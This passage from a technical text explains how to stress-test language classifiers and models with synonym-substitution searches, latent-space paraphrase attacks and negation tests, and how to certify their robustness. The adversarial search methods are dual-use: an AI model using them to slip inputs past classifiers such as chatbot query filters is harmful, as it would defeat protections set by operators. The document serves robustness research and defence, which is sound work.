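A gradient step does not lead exactly from one word to another, so a search over synonym lists usually tries replacements directly. A greedy search deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the score falls without them. It then takes the top-ranked word, tries every synonym on its list and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If the label has not changed, it moves on to the next word. For an 80-word review with four possible replacements per word, this takes at most 80 + 320 = 400 runs of the classifier, whereas trying every combination would take 5⁸⁰. The tester needs only the scores, so the method works on a commercial service that returns them.

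A greedy search is fast because it never revises a choice, but this also makes it miss failures. Suppose "the movie was good" has a positive score of 0.80, which falls to 0.60 with "nice" and to 0.70 with "great". The search keeps "nice". If replacing "movie" then lowers the score only to 0.53, the search ends without finding a failure. But "the picture was great" might score 0.45, because the effect of one word can depend on another. This sentence has only nine versions, so a tester should try them all. For longer texts, a beam search keeps several of the best partial versions at each stage, but this takes more runs.

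### Searching for whole sentences

Word replacement can't turn "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller". Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA*, describe a search that can make changes of this kind. It uses a text autoencoder, which pairs an encoder with a decoder that turns a vector back into a sentence. The search moves through the continuous space of these vectors, called the latent space, but tests only the decoded sentences:

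1. Encode the original sentence.
2. Draw a batch of random vectors centred on the result.
3. Decode each vector into a sentence and run the system under test on it.
4. Shift the centre and adjust the spread of the random draws to favour vectors whose sentences did the most damage, with a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the centre and the original vector.
5. Repeat from step 2, then check which of the sentences are valid paraphrases.

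Every failure this method finds is a sentence that a user could type, unlike most failures inside a norm-bounded ball. The method also needs no gradients from the classifier. But a nearby vector can decode to a sentence with a different meaning, so the final check is essential.

Zinkovich and colleagues attacked six versions of models that find and outline an object in a photograph from a query such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?" They measured the damage as the loss of overlap between the model's outline and the correct one. They did not attack text classifiers, but to test a sentiment classifier, we could measure the fall in the correct label's score instead.

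### Running a test set made from a rule

Testing a linguistic rule takes less searching. The tester generates the edited texts, checks their labels and finalizes the set before running the classifier, so that nobody can select texts because they cause errors. The tester runs the classifier on the original and edited texts under the same settings, stores every output and scores each type of edit separately.

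Faghih and colleagues followed this procedure, using GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase questions. Besides meeting the limit on word overlap, each paraphrase had to be classified by GPT-4.1-mini as asking for the same information as the original, and a separate entailment model had to find that the two entailed each other. Five annotators then examined about 1,250 pairs, and their judgments agreed with the automatic checks in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

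### What to measure

Several measures can summarise the same outputs:

- Average accuracy is the share of all edited texts that the classifier labels correctly.
- Strict accuracy is the share of inputs that it labels correctly in every version.
- The label flip rate is the share of inputs for which at least one label-preserving edit changes the output.
- The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which a search finds an edit that causes an error.

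A classifier's average error on paraphrases can be much lower than the share of texts with at least one paraphrase that flips the label. Suppose a classifier labels every original text correctly, each text has ten paraphrases, and each paraphrase has a 3 per cent chance of flipping the label, independently of the others. The average error on paraphrases is 3 per cent. The chance that all ten paraphrases of a text keep the label is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, so about 26 per cent of texts have at least one flip.

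The flip rate also depends on how many paraphrases the tester tries and on whether the errors occur in the same texts. The average error is 3 per cent throughout this table.

| Paraphrases per text | Flip rate if flips are independent | Flip rate if the same texts always flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 3% |
| 50 | 78% | 3% |

A flip rate means little without the number of edits per text. For edits that change the correct label, such as negation, the error rate is instead the share of texts whose predicted label stays the same.

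Researchers also have to report consistency alongside accuracy on the original texts, because ranking models by consistency alone can put the worst ones first. Doan and colleagues gave seven language models three statements and a claim, and asked whether the claim was true, false or undetermined. When they added or removed a negation in an irrelevant statement, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B kept their answers in 100 per cent of cases, more than any other model. But these two were also the worst of the seven, because they answered "true" to nearly everything and were right only half the time. Qwen3-8B kept its answer in 98.9 per cent of cases and was also right 98.9 per cent of the time.

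A model's accuracy can stay the same even when rewording changes its results on individual questions. In Faghih and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 3 1.7B got 16.9 per cent of the questions in one benchmark right, whether they scored its answer to the original wording or its most common result across all wordings. Yet these two results differed for 23 per cent of the questions, with the gains and losses cancelling out.

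### How models of 2025 fared under paraphrase

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and six sizes of Qwen 3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Other language models graded each answer to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

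The table gives percentages for three of the models. "Mixed results" is the share of questions for which the model's results differed between wordings.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 15.1 |
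| GPT-4.1 | MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | SimpleQA | 4.2 | 4.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 61.3 | 25.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | GSM8K | 94.2 | 88.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | MATH-500 | 92.5 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleQA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 30.9 | 28.8 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 84.9 | 80.0 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 31.8 |

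Average accuracy changed by at most 7.3 points for any model, but mixed results were common. Llama 3.1 8B looks very consistent on SimpleQA only because it nearly always declined to answer. Qwen 3 32B gave so few correct answers there that most of its variation must be between wrong answers and refusals.

GPT-4.1 answered most GSM8K questions correctly in every wording, and its errors were concentrated in a minority of questions. Each question had about nine wordings, including the original. If the model had erred on 10 per cent of wordings at random, more than 60 per cent of questions would have had both correct and incorrect answers, but only 15 per cent did.

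Larger versions of Qwen 3 were more consistent, and so were versions that reasoned at length before answering, but neither size nor reasoning made them fully consistent. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Brittlebench recorded a small loss for Claude Opus 4.5, but that is a change in average accuracy, which doesn't show how many individual answers changed. The same was true of Qwen 3 1.7B.

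### Plain and negated prompts

Negation is a harder test because the model must change its answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which the model had to complete with one more word. They wrote 162 questions in four templates each and compared a model's scores for two candidate words, one correct for the plain prompt and the other for the negated one. Guessing would be right half the time.

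They also measured sensitivity, the share of prompts for which adding "not" shifted the odds towards the word that is correct after negation. If the odds of "frog" over "mammal" fall from 20:1 to 2:1, the model is sensitive to "not" but still gives the wrong answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Plain accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
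| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

So "not" nearly always had the right effect inside these models, but the effect was often too small to change the answer. The intervention in the last column helps to explain why. A language model processes text in layers, and a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw information from earlier ones. From a chosen layer onward, Zhou and colleagues stopped the final position from drawing on anything except itself and the first token. This raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 points. They conclude that attention in the later layers promotes words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian", and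 overrides the correct processing of "not". The table shows results for the best layer in each model, which somewhat inflates the gains, and about a third of the answers were still wrong.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested newer models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks, and 105,048 negated questions remained after checks. They then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave a different answer to the negated one.

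| Model | Accuracy on plain questions | Answers changed under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% |

Even Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer, such as "Madrid", about 40 per cent of the time. The six open-weight models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. When models changed their answer, 87 to 98 per cent of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city.

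These figures may overstate the difficulty of negation. Yoon and colleagues required the questions to be grammatical and unambiguous, but not natural. People seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model that treats the "not" as a mistake may be giving the answer a user would usually want. In an ordinary sentence such as "The movie was not good", the "not" is clearly intended.

Their interventions nevertheless support the view that models register negation but respond too weakly. They calculated the average change that negation makes to Gemma 3 12B's internal vector at the final position. Subtracting this change on prompts the model had handled correctly restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. In one part of the attention mechanism, the share of attention on the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent in successes, but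 only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent in failures. Doubling the changes that negation caused in a selected group of the model's units corrected some failures, cutting the share of repeated answers from 100 to 58.6 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to a separate shortcut in later layers, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is itself too weak. Both could contribute, since an answer stays the same whenever the support for it exceeds the signal against it.

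Doan and colleagues found that models did much better on their statements and claims, which require no recall. With one statement about the same event as the claim, Qwen3-8B was right 100 per cent of the time, Gemma 3 12B 99.7 per cent, Granite 4.1 8B 95.9 per cent, Phi-4 Mini 93.3 per cent and OLMo 3 7B 90.1 per cent. Only Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were near 50 per cent. This suggests that "not" causes the most errors when it conflicts with a strong association the model has learned.

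Doan and colleagues also located a component of the internal vectors in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini that tracks whether exactly one of the statement and the claim is negated. Replacing it with the component from a prompt where the opposite was true reversed the answer in over 99 per cent of cases, provided that both prompts contained a statement about the claimed event. The models did worse on 155 pairs of natural sentences from an entailment dataset, each in four versions with neither sentence, only the first, only the second or both negated. Qwen3-8B labelled 80.2 per cent of the versions correctly and Phi-4 Mini 54.8 per cent, but they got all four versions right for only 54.8 and 18.1 per cent of the pairs, respectively.

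Hasan and colleagues tested larger models on their questions about "probably", "might" and "must", with reasoning switched off where possible. With valid and invalid inferences weighted equally, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 88 per cent on plain questions to 50.5 per cent on negated ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 82 to 56 per cent. Some of the negated questions were ambiguous, which accounts for part of the fall.

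### How a test can mislead

A weak search makes a system look more robust than it is. Zinkovich and colleagues ran several attacks on the same model, LISA 7B, and counted how often each found an accepted paraphrase that reduced the overlap by at least 10 per cent. On one dataset, a gradient-based attack that replaces tokens succeeded for 8.4 per cent of queries, asking a language model for paraphrases succeeded for 25.1 per cent, and SPARTA succeeded for 42.4 per cent. Taking the best result from all the methods gave 58.1 per cent, so running only the gradient-based attack would have missed most of the failures. SPARTA was not always the strongest attack. Against another model, LISA++, on a second dataset, it succeeded for 23.1 per cent of queries, while PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises its paraphrases, succeeded for 31.8 per cent. Running several different searches and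 combining their results is safer.

Edits with wrong labels have the opposite effect. Zinkovich and colleagues found that language models accepted paraphrases that read like riddles, such as one that replaced "the sauce" with a long description of something that was neither the main ingredient nor the garnish. They improved the instructions and added two filters, then compared the results with their own labels for 310 pairs. Only 67 per cent of the paraphrases that passed were valid. Much of the 58.1 per cent may therefore consist of bad paraphrases.

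The same problem matters most for accurate models, because they have few real errors. Faghih and colleagues repeated their GSM8K test using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of questions on which GPT-4.1's result on the original wording differed from its most common result fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent. For GPT-4.1-mini it fell from 2.7 to 1.4 per cent, and for Llama 3 8B only from 13.7 to 13.1 per cent. The stricter check thus removed between a third and a half of the apparent instability of the two better models.

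An ambiguous edit can sharply lower a model's score even if the model reasons correctly. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that ...?" with versions that use "not correct" and "not valid". With the second wording, scores fell from 78.5 to 17.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 78.1 to 20.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 77.6 to 13.7 per cent for Gemma 4 12B. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the models were not guessing. If "Is it not correct that ...?" is read as expecting a yes, the correct answers swap, and the three models would score 82.5, 79.2 and 86.3 per cent, slightly better than on the unambiguous wording. The models seem to have read the question as many people would.

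Memorisation can also distort the results. If the original questions were in a model's training data, the model may have memorised them and do worse on any new wording. Faghih and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain their results, because models also got many original questions wrong but answered a paraphrase correctly. Memorisation could still account for some of the drop in average accuracy.

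Training on the test's own pattern is a clearer danger. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from one benchmark by showing it acceptable answers. On new questions from that benchmark, the share of changed answers rose from 58 to 97 per cent, but the model had learned to give a stock answer. Within each category, such as cities, a single answer made up 92 per cent of its replies on average, up from 9 per cent before training. When the original answer matched the model's most common reply under negation, the share of changed answers fell from 34 to 19 per cent. A negation test therefore needs cases in which the obvious alternative is wrong. For a sentiment classifier, these include "not only good but moving" and "not bad", which a classifier that treats every "not" as negative would get wrong.

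Random variation between runs can look like sensitivity to wording. Language models often choose their words partly at random, and a hosted model may vary slightly even with random sampling turned off, because rounding can differ from run to run. Suppose a model's answer to an identical text differs from its first answer on 2 per cent of reruns. With ten paraphrases per text, about 18 per cent of texts would show a flip even if wording had no effect. Faghih and colleagues turned off random sampling for this reason. Hasan and colleagues did the same but ran each prompt only once, so their results don't show how much variation remained. A tester can measure this variation by submitting the original text as many times as there are paraphrases and calculating the flip rate in the same way, then count only the excess over that rate as evidence of sensitivity to wording.

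## Proving that a classifier is robust over a whole set

Even when a search finds no errors, a better search might find one. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with a classifier of handwritten digits. They attacked an image of an 8 with projected gradient descent, using 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the classifier still classified the worst image they found within an L-infinity distance of 0.1 as an 8. An exhaustive search within the same distance then found an image that it classified as a 2. A certificate rules this out because it is a proof that the label is the same for every input in a stated set. Some certificates are weaker and give only a statistical guarantee.

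A certificate applies to one trained classifier, one set of inputs and one label, so retraining the classifier invalidates it. A certificate does not show that the label is correct, so researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. If a set is small, researchers can prove robustness by running the classifier on every member and checking that the label stays the same. The methods below are for sets too large to list.

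### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation follows a whole box of inputs through a network by keeping only the lowest and highest value that each number can take at every stage. A linear layer computes weighted sums. For each sum, the method applies the weights to the midpoints of the incoming ranges to get the new midpoint. It then multiplies half the width of each range by the absolute value of its weight and adds the results to get the new half-width. A ReLU, which commonly follows a linear layer, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the method applies it to both ends of the range.

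Take the toy vectors again, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2), "bad" at (0.9, −0.1) and "nice" at (1.2, 0.6). Suppose a classifier computes the score x₁ + 3x₂ and answers "positive" if it is above zero. "Good" scores 1.6. For an L-infinity ball of radius 0.35 around "good", the calculation is:

1. The first number lies between 0.65 and 1.35, and the second between −0.15 and 0.55.
2. The midpoint of the score is 1.0 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6.
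3. Its half-width is 1 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.35 = 1.4.
4. The score therefore lies between 0.2 and 3.0.

A ReLU at this point would not change the range, because both ends are positive. If the range had been −0.4 to 3.6, a ReLU would have made it 0 to 3.6.

The lowest possible score in the box is above zero, so the classifier provably answers "positive" everywhere in it. But the box contains "bad", which scores 0.6, so the proof guarantees that the classifier wrongly labels "the movie was bad" as positive. The proof doesn't cover the synonym "nice", which is outside the box because its second number is 0.05 too high.

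### Loose bounds, tighter bounds and exact solvers

The bounds in this example are exact because the classifier has a single layer. With more layers, interval bounds become loose. Suppose another classifier has two hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂),

and its score is h₁ − h₂. It gives all three words the same scores as before. Over the same box, h₁ lies between 1.15 and 3.25. The sum inside h₂ lies between −0.45 and 1.65, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.65. The lowest score that these ranges allow is 1.15 − 1.65 = −0.5, and there is no proof.

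No vector in the box scores −0.5, because h₁ is at its lowest only when x₁ is 0.65, while h₂ is at its highest only when x₁ is 1.35. Interval bound propagation doesn't track this shared dependence on x₁ because it stores a separate range for each unit.

A linear relaxation keeps the connection by bounding each unit with a formula in x₁ and x₂ instead of a pair of numbers. Between −0.45 and 1.65, the ReLU's graph never rises above the line joining its endpoints, so h₂ is at most 0.786 × (x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.45). Substituting this formula into the score gives an expression whose lowest value in the box is 0.05, which is just enough for a proof.

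An exact solver checks both states of every ReLU that could be on or off. If h₂ is on, the score is x₁ + 3x₂ and can fall to 0.2. If h₂ is off, the score is 2x₁ + x₂ and can't fall below 1.625. The true minimum is therefore 0.2.

| Method | Lower bound on the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | −0.5 | No proof |
| Linear relaxation | 0.05 | Proof |
| Exact solver | 0.2 | Proof |

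When a relaxed method fails to prove robustness, we can't tell whether the classifier is not robust or the bounds are too loose. An exact solver that runs to the end always gives either a proof or an input with a different label. But every undecided ReLU can double the number of cases the solver has to check, so a layer of 128 units could produce 2¹²⁸ cases. Modern verifiers combine the two approaches by computing relaxed bounds first and splitting a unit into its two states only where those bounds fail.

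Interval bounds remain useful because computing them takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, so they can be recomputed throughout training. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of two losses, one for the ordinary output and one for the worst output that the interval bounds allow. They slowly increased the radius from zero. This training produced networks for which the bounds were tight. On handwritten digits at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, the share of images without a verified correct answer fell to 8.05 per cent, from 19.32 per cent for the best earlier method. On small colour photographs at a radius of 8/255, it was still 67.96 per cent.

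For text, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used interval bounds to cover every combination of listed synonyms. A review by Casadio and colleagues describes methods for certifying other rules. A method by Welbl and colleagues can prove that a model does not become more confident as words are removed from its input, which rules out a form of over-stability. Another, by Zhang and colleagues, covers programmable string transformations.

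Network size is the main obstacle. According to Casadio and colleagues, the best-performing verifier, α,β-CROWN, handles networks with tens of millions of parameters (adjustable numbers). BERT has about 110 million, and recent language models have billions.

### Certifying a vote over synonyms

For larger models, researchers can certify a modified classifier instead of analysing the original. In randomized smoothing, the system makes many random variants of an input, classifies each one and outputs the most common label. A limited change to the input changes only some of the variants, which limits how much it can shift the vote. Calculating this limit requires only the classifier's outputs, so the method works for classifiers of any size or design.

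Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, used this idea to certify synonym substitution. Each word has a synonym list, which contains the replacements open to an attacker, and a sampling list of up to 100 related words, from which the system draws its random variants. A word and its synonym have similar sampling lists, so their variants are similar too. The overlap of a word is the share of its sampling list that also appears on the sampling list of its synonym, taking the worst synonym. If an attacker may replace every word, let

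q = 1 − (the product of the overlaps of all the words).

Ye and colleagues prove that no choice of synonyms can change any label's share of the vote by more than q. The top label can lose at most q and the runner-up can gain at most q, so the prediction cannot change if the top label leads by more than 2q.

Suppose that "the" and "was" have no synonyms, and that the overlap is 0.90 for "movie" and 0.95 for "good". Then q is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145. If the classifier labels 80 per cent of the variants of "the movie was good" positive and 20 per cent negative, the lead is 0.60. This exceeds 2q, which is 0.29, so every combination of synonyms keeps the label. A split of 60 to 40 would give a lead of only 0.20, which is too small to guarantee this.

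The method can certify texts as long as film reviews because many overlaps can be exactly 1. If every overlap in an 80-word review were 0.99, q would be 0.55 and the lead would have to exceed 1.1, which is impossible. But if chains of synonyms link a word to no more than 100 words in total, all of those words share one sampling list, and swapping one for another does not increase q. Longer lists therefore make certificates easier to obtain, but they also add noise. Going from 20 to 100 words per list raised certified accuracy on the IMDB film reviews from 65.58 to 81.16 per cent, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. With 1,000 words, ordinary accuracy fell from 88 to 68 per cent.

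These figures are for a small network, on which the interval method of Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues certified 79.74 per cent. With BERT, Ye and colleagues reached 87.35 per cent. Ordinary BERT classified 91 per cent of the unaltered reviews correctly, but only 20.1 per cent under attack by TextFooler. Results vary widely between datasets. On Amazon reviews, the small network's certified accuracy was 24.92 per cent, compared with 14.00 per cent using interval bounds.

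A SAFER certificate covers every text made by replacing any number of words with entries from their synonym lists. It doesn't cover typos, added words or "an enjoyable thriller". It applies only to the vote, not to a single run of BERT. Because the system estimates the vote from a sample, it can also issue a false certificate. Ye and colleagues set the chance of error at 1 per cent, so if some combination of synonyms would change the label, the procedure issues a false certificate at most one time in a hundred.

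Certified accuracy does not measure the quality of the synonym lists, which contain words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 after an adjustment that moves antonyms apart. Voting over a hundred neighbours could also blur the difference between a word and its antonym, and certified accuracy would not reveal this.

### Certifying a number of changed words

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, apply smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5. Their certificates have no synonym list. Each one gives a number d and covers every text that differs from the original in at most d words. The method has four steps:

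1. A language model shortens the text to its most important words.
2. A program makes 1,000 variants by replacing a random selection of those words with synonyms.
3. It embeds the variants, groups them into clusters and keeps only the largest cluster.
4. The language model labels the remaining variants, and the most common label wins.

The mathematics depends on how often a variant retains a word that an attacker has changed. If the shortened text has n words and each variant retains s of them, the chance of retaining at least one of d changed words is

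Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With ten words, three of them retained, Δ is 0.30 for one changed word and 0.53 for two. A factor γ, between 0 and 1, allows for variants that retain a changed word but get the same label anyway. With two possible labels, the winner's share p must satisfy p − γΔ > 0.5.

At a nominal confidence of 95 per cent, the average d was 1.58 for sentences from film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for mathematics problems. Two earlier smoothing methods did somewhat worse on all three. The vote also worked as a practical defence in a test with another model, Vicuna. The TextBugger attack succeeded on 29.8 per cent of news articles against the vote, compared with 47.1 per cent against a method that hides words without replacing them.

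The 95 per cent covers only sampling error, and the certificate also relies on assumptions that may be false. Nobody can measure γ without trying every possible attack, so Wang and colleagues set it equal to p, assuming that a variant's label is roughly independent of whether it retains a changed word. The choice of γ matters in close cases. If p is 0.75 and Δ is 0.30, the safe choice of γ = 1 gives 0.45 and no certificate, while γ = 0.75 gives 0.525 and a certificate. Independence is least plausible for a word like "good", which decides the label and is therefore what an attacker would change.

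The proof also assumes that the original and the altered text produce identical variants whenever the changed words are among those replaced. This can fail when a program looks up synonyms, because it may replace "good" with "great" but "bad" with "poor". An attacker's change could also make the language model select different words in the shortening step. These certificates are therefore better read as estimates of robustness than as proofs.

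Even a valid certificate of this kind would cover texts whose correct label differs from the original's, because a limit on the number of changed words still lets "bad" replace "good". In a mathematics problem, changing one number usually changes the answer. A model that provably gave the same answer after any one-word change would get many of the altered problems wrong, so a larger d is not always an improvement.

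### Certifying random typos and formats

A weaker guarantee may be enough for a user who makes an occasional typo, since that user is not searching for the worst one. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify that at least 90 per cent of random changes to a prompt leave the answer correct. They study format changes, which alter the layout of the template around a question, and text changes, which introduce keyboard typos, markup, and invisible or lookalike characters. Neither kind rewords the question. Like average accuracy, this kind of guarantee offers little protection against an attacker, who can try many changes and keep one that works.

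The certificates depend on the margin, which is the distance between the model's internal vector and the point where the answer would become wrong. By Chebyshev's inequality, the reduction in margin caused by random changes is more than 3.16 standard deviations from its average at most 10 per cent of the time. Suppose a prompt has a margin of 2.0, and random typos reduce it by 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.4. The remaining margin of 1.5 exceeds 3.16 × 0.4, or 1.26, so the prompt gets a certificate that typos will make the answer wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. If the average reduction were 1.0, the remaining margin of 1.0 would be too small for a certificate.

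This suggests estimating the average shift and subtracting it from the model's output, which takes little computation. The table gives the average percentage of prompts that Zhou and colleagues could certify with Chebyshev's inequality before and after this correction.

| Model | Formats, before | Formats, after | Text changes, before | Text changes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 | 17.4 | 20.7 | 29.5 |
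| OLMo 3 7B | 8.9 | 36.4 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.4 | 55.7 | 32.4 | 63.8 |

The models answered nearly all altered versions of the certified prompts correctly, so the guarantee is conservative. The starting figures are low partly because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which random changes had reduced accuracy. For text changes, the correction also lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts by an average of 16.4 per cent for Llama, 12.8 per cent for OLMo and 1.1 per cent for Qwen.

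### Boxes around rewritten sentences

Casadio and colleagues kept the geometric proof methods but let linguistic rules determine the shape of the set. They studied small classifiers that could filter queries to a chatbot. One detects questions such as "Are you a robot?", so that the chatbot can disclose what it is. The other detects medical queries, so that the chatbot can decline to give advice. An encoder embeds each query, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the query from a vector of 30 numbers. The certificates cover only queries that the filter should catch, because missing one is worse than a false alarm.

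Each box encloses the embeddings of several versions of a query, and runs from the smallest to the largest value in each dimension. Rotating the axes first to match the directions in which the embeddings vary most makes the boxes fit more closely. Some boxes come from typos, some from word-level edits such as deleting a word, changing the word order or adding "not", and others from whole-sentence rewrites by a language model called Polyjuice.

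For comparison, they put L-infinity balls of radius 0.005 and 0.05 around the same queries. They then measured how many of the balls or boxes they could verify, and how many of a large collection of rewritten queries had embeddings inside at least one ball or box. ERAN is a verifier that uses relaxed bounds, and Marabou is an exact solver.

| Queries | Set around each query | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Rewrites inside |
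|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Ball, radius 0.005 | 97.86% | Not reported | 0.09% |
| Medical | Ball, radius 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical | Box from whole-sentence rewrites | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Robot | Ball, radius 0.005 | 88.67% | Not reported | 1.95% |
| Robot | Ball, radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot | Box from word-level edits | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |

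Almost all the small balls around medical queries are verified, but together they contain only 10 of 11,209 rewrites. Reporting only the verification rate would make the filter look very robust, even though the proofs cover hardly any text except the original queries. The larger balls contain more than a quarter of the rewrites, but few of these balls are verified. The rule-based boxes contain at least as many rewrites as the larger balls and are easier to verify.

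Using ERAN exaggerates this advantage. The medical boxes lead the larger balls by 45 percentage points with ERAN but by only 24 with Marabou, so many of the balls that ERAN could not verify were robust. The boxes also contain only 28 more medical rewrites than the balls, so the benefit on that dataset is entirely in verification. The percentages in the last column include rewrites in sets that failed verification, so they do not measure proven coverage. For example, the balls around robot questions contain 38.47 per cent of the rewrites, but ERAN verified none of those balls.

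Size also explains part of the gain, because a smaller set is easier to verify. The medical boxes made by inserting a letter have, on average, less than a hundredth of the volume of the larger balls, and Marabou verified 64.65 per cent of them. A hundredfold difference in volume is smaller than it sounds, because in 30 dimensions it takes only about a 17 per cent increase in the length of a box's sides to produce it. The boxes from whole-sentence rewrites are on average 200 times larger than the balls but still easier to verify, which suggests that shape matters too, although a few huge boxes could account for that average. The fairest comparison is between the word-level boxes and the larger balls for robot questions, because their average volumes differ by less than a third. The boxes do better on both measures there, which supports Casadio and colleagues' view that both size and shape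 contribute.

### Training classifiers that are easier to verify

The same study compared two ways of training the filters on rewrites. Data augmentation adds the rewritten queries to the training examples. Adversarial training uses projected gradient descent to find the worst vector inside each ball or box, then trains the filter to label that vector correctly. The table gives accuracy on ordinary medical queries and the percentage of sets that Marabou verified.

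| Training | Accuracy | Balls, radius 0.05 | Boxes from typos | Boxes from whole-sentence rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.49 | 37.96 | 64.03 | 61.57 |
| Adversarial, in balls of radius 0.05 | 95.04 | 62.57 | 79.32 | 66.22 |
| Adversarial, in boxes from typos | 95.09 | 51.70 | 77.59 | 76.58 |
| Adversarial, in boxes from whole-sentence rewrites | 93.49 | 57.45 | 81.94 | 82.24 |
| Augmentation with typos | 93.46 | 1.14 | 37.05 | 49.65 |
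| Augmentation with whole-sentence rewrites | 93.19 | 5.77 | 39.00 | 38.22 |

Augmentation made the classifier much harder to verify, even on boxes around the kind of rewrite that augmentation had added. A likely reason is that each added example constrains the label only at its own vector, so the classifier can fit the examples with a more irregular boundary. A box fails verification if that boundary crosses it anywhere, so a low verification rate does not mean that the classifier mislabels the rewrites themselves. Adversarial training looks for errors between the examples, where a proof would otherwise fail.

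Training on boxes from whole-sentence rewrites raised the verification rate for those boxes from 61.57 to 82.24 per cent, while training on balls raised it only to 66.22 per cent. This is the study's strongest evidence that linguistic knowledge helps, but the 16-point gap is unusual. On boxes from typos, the classifier trained on balls came within 3 points of the best result. For robot questions, the verification rate for word-level boxes was 41.93 per cent after training on balls and 45.12 per cent after training on those boxes.

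The solver may also have affected the result. ERAN verified 59.76 per cent of the whole-sentence boxes after training on balls and 57.36 per cent after training on the boxes, which reverses the order. Marabou left some provable boxes unproved, since it verified 82.24 per cent of a set of boxes and α,β-CROWN verified 88.41 per cent of the same set. Casadio and colleagues compared Marabou with α,β-CROWN only on the classifier trained on whole-sentence boxes, so we don't know how much of the 16-point gap would remain with a stronger solver.

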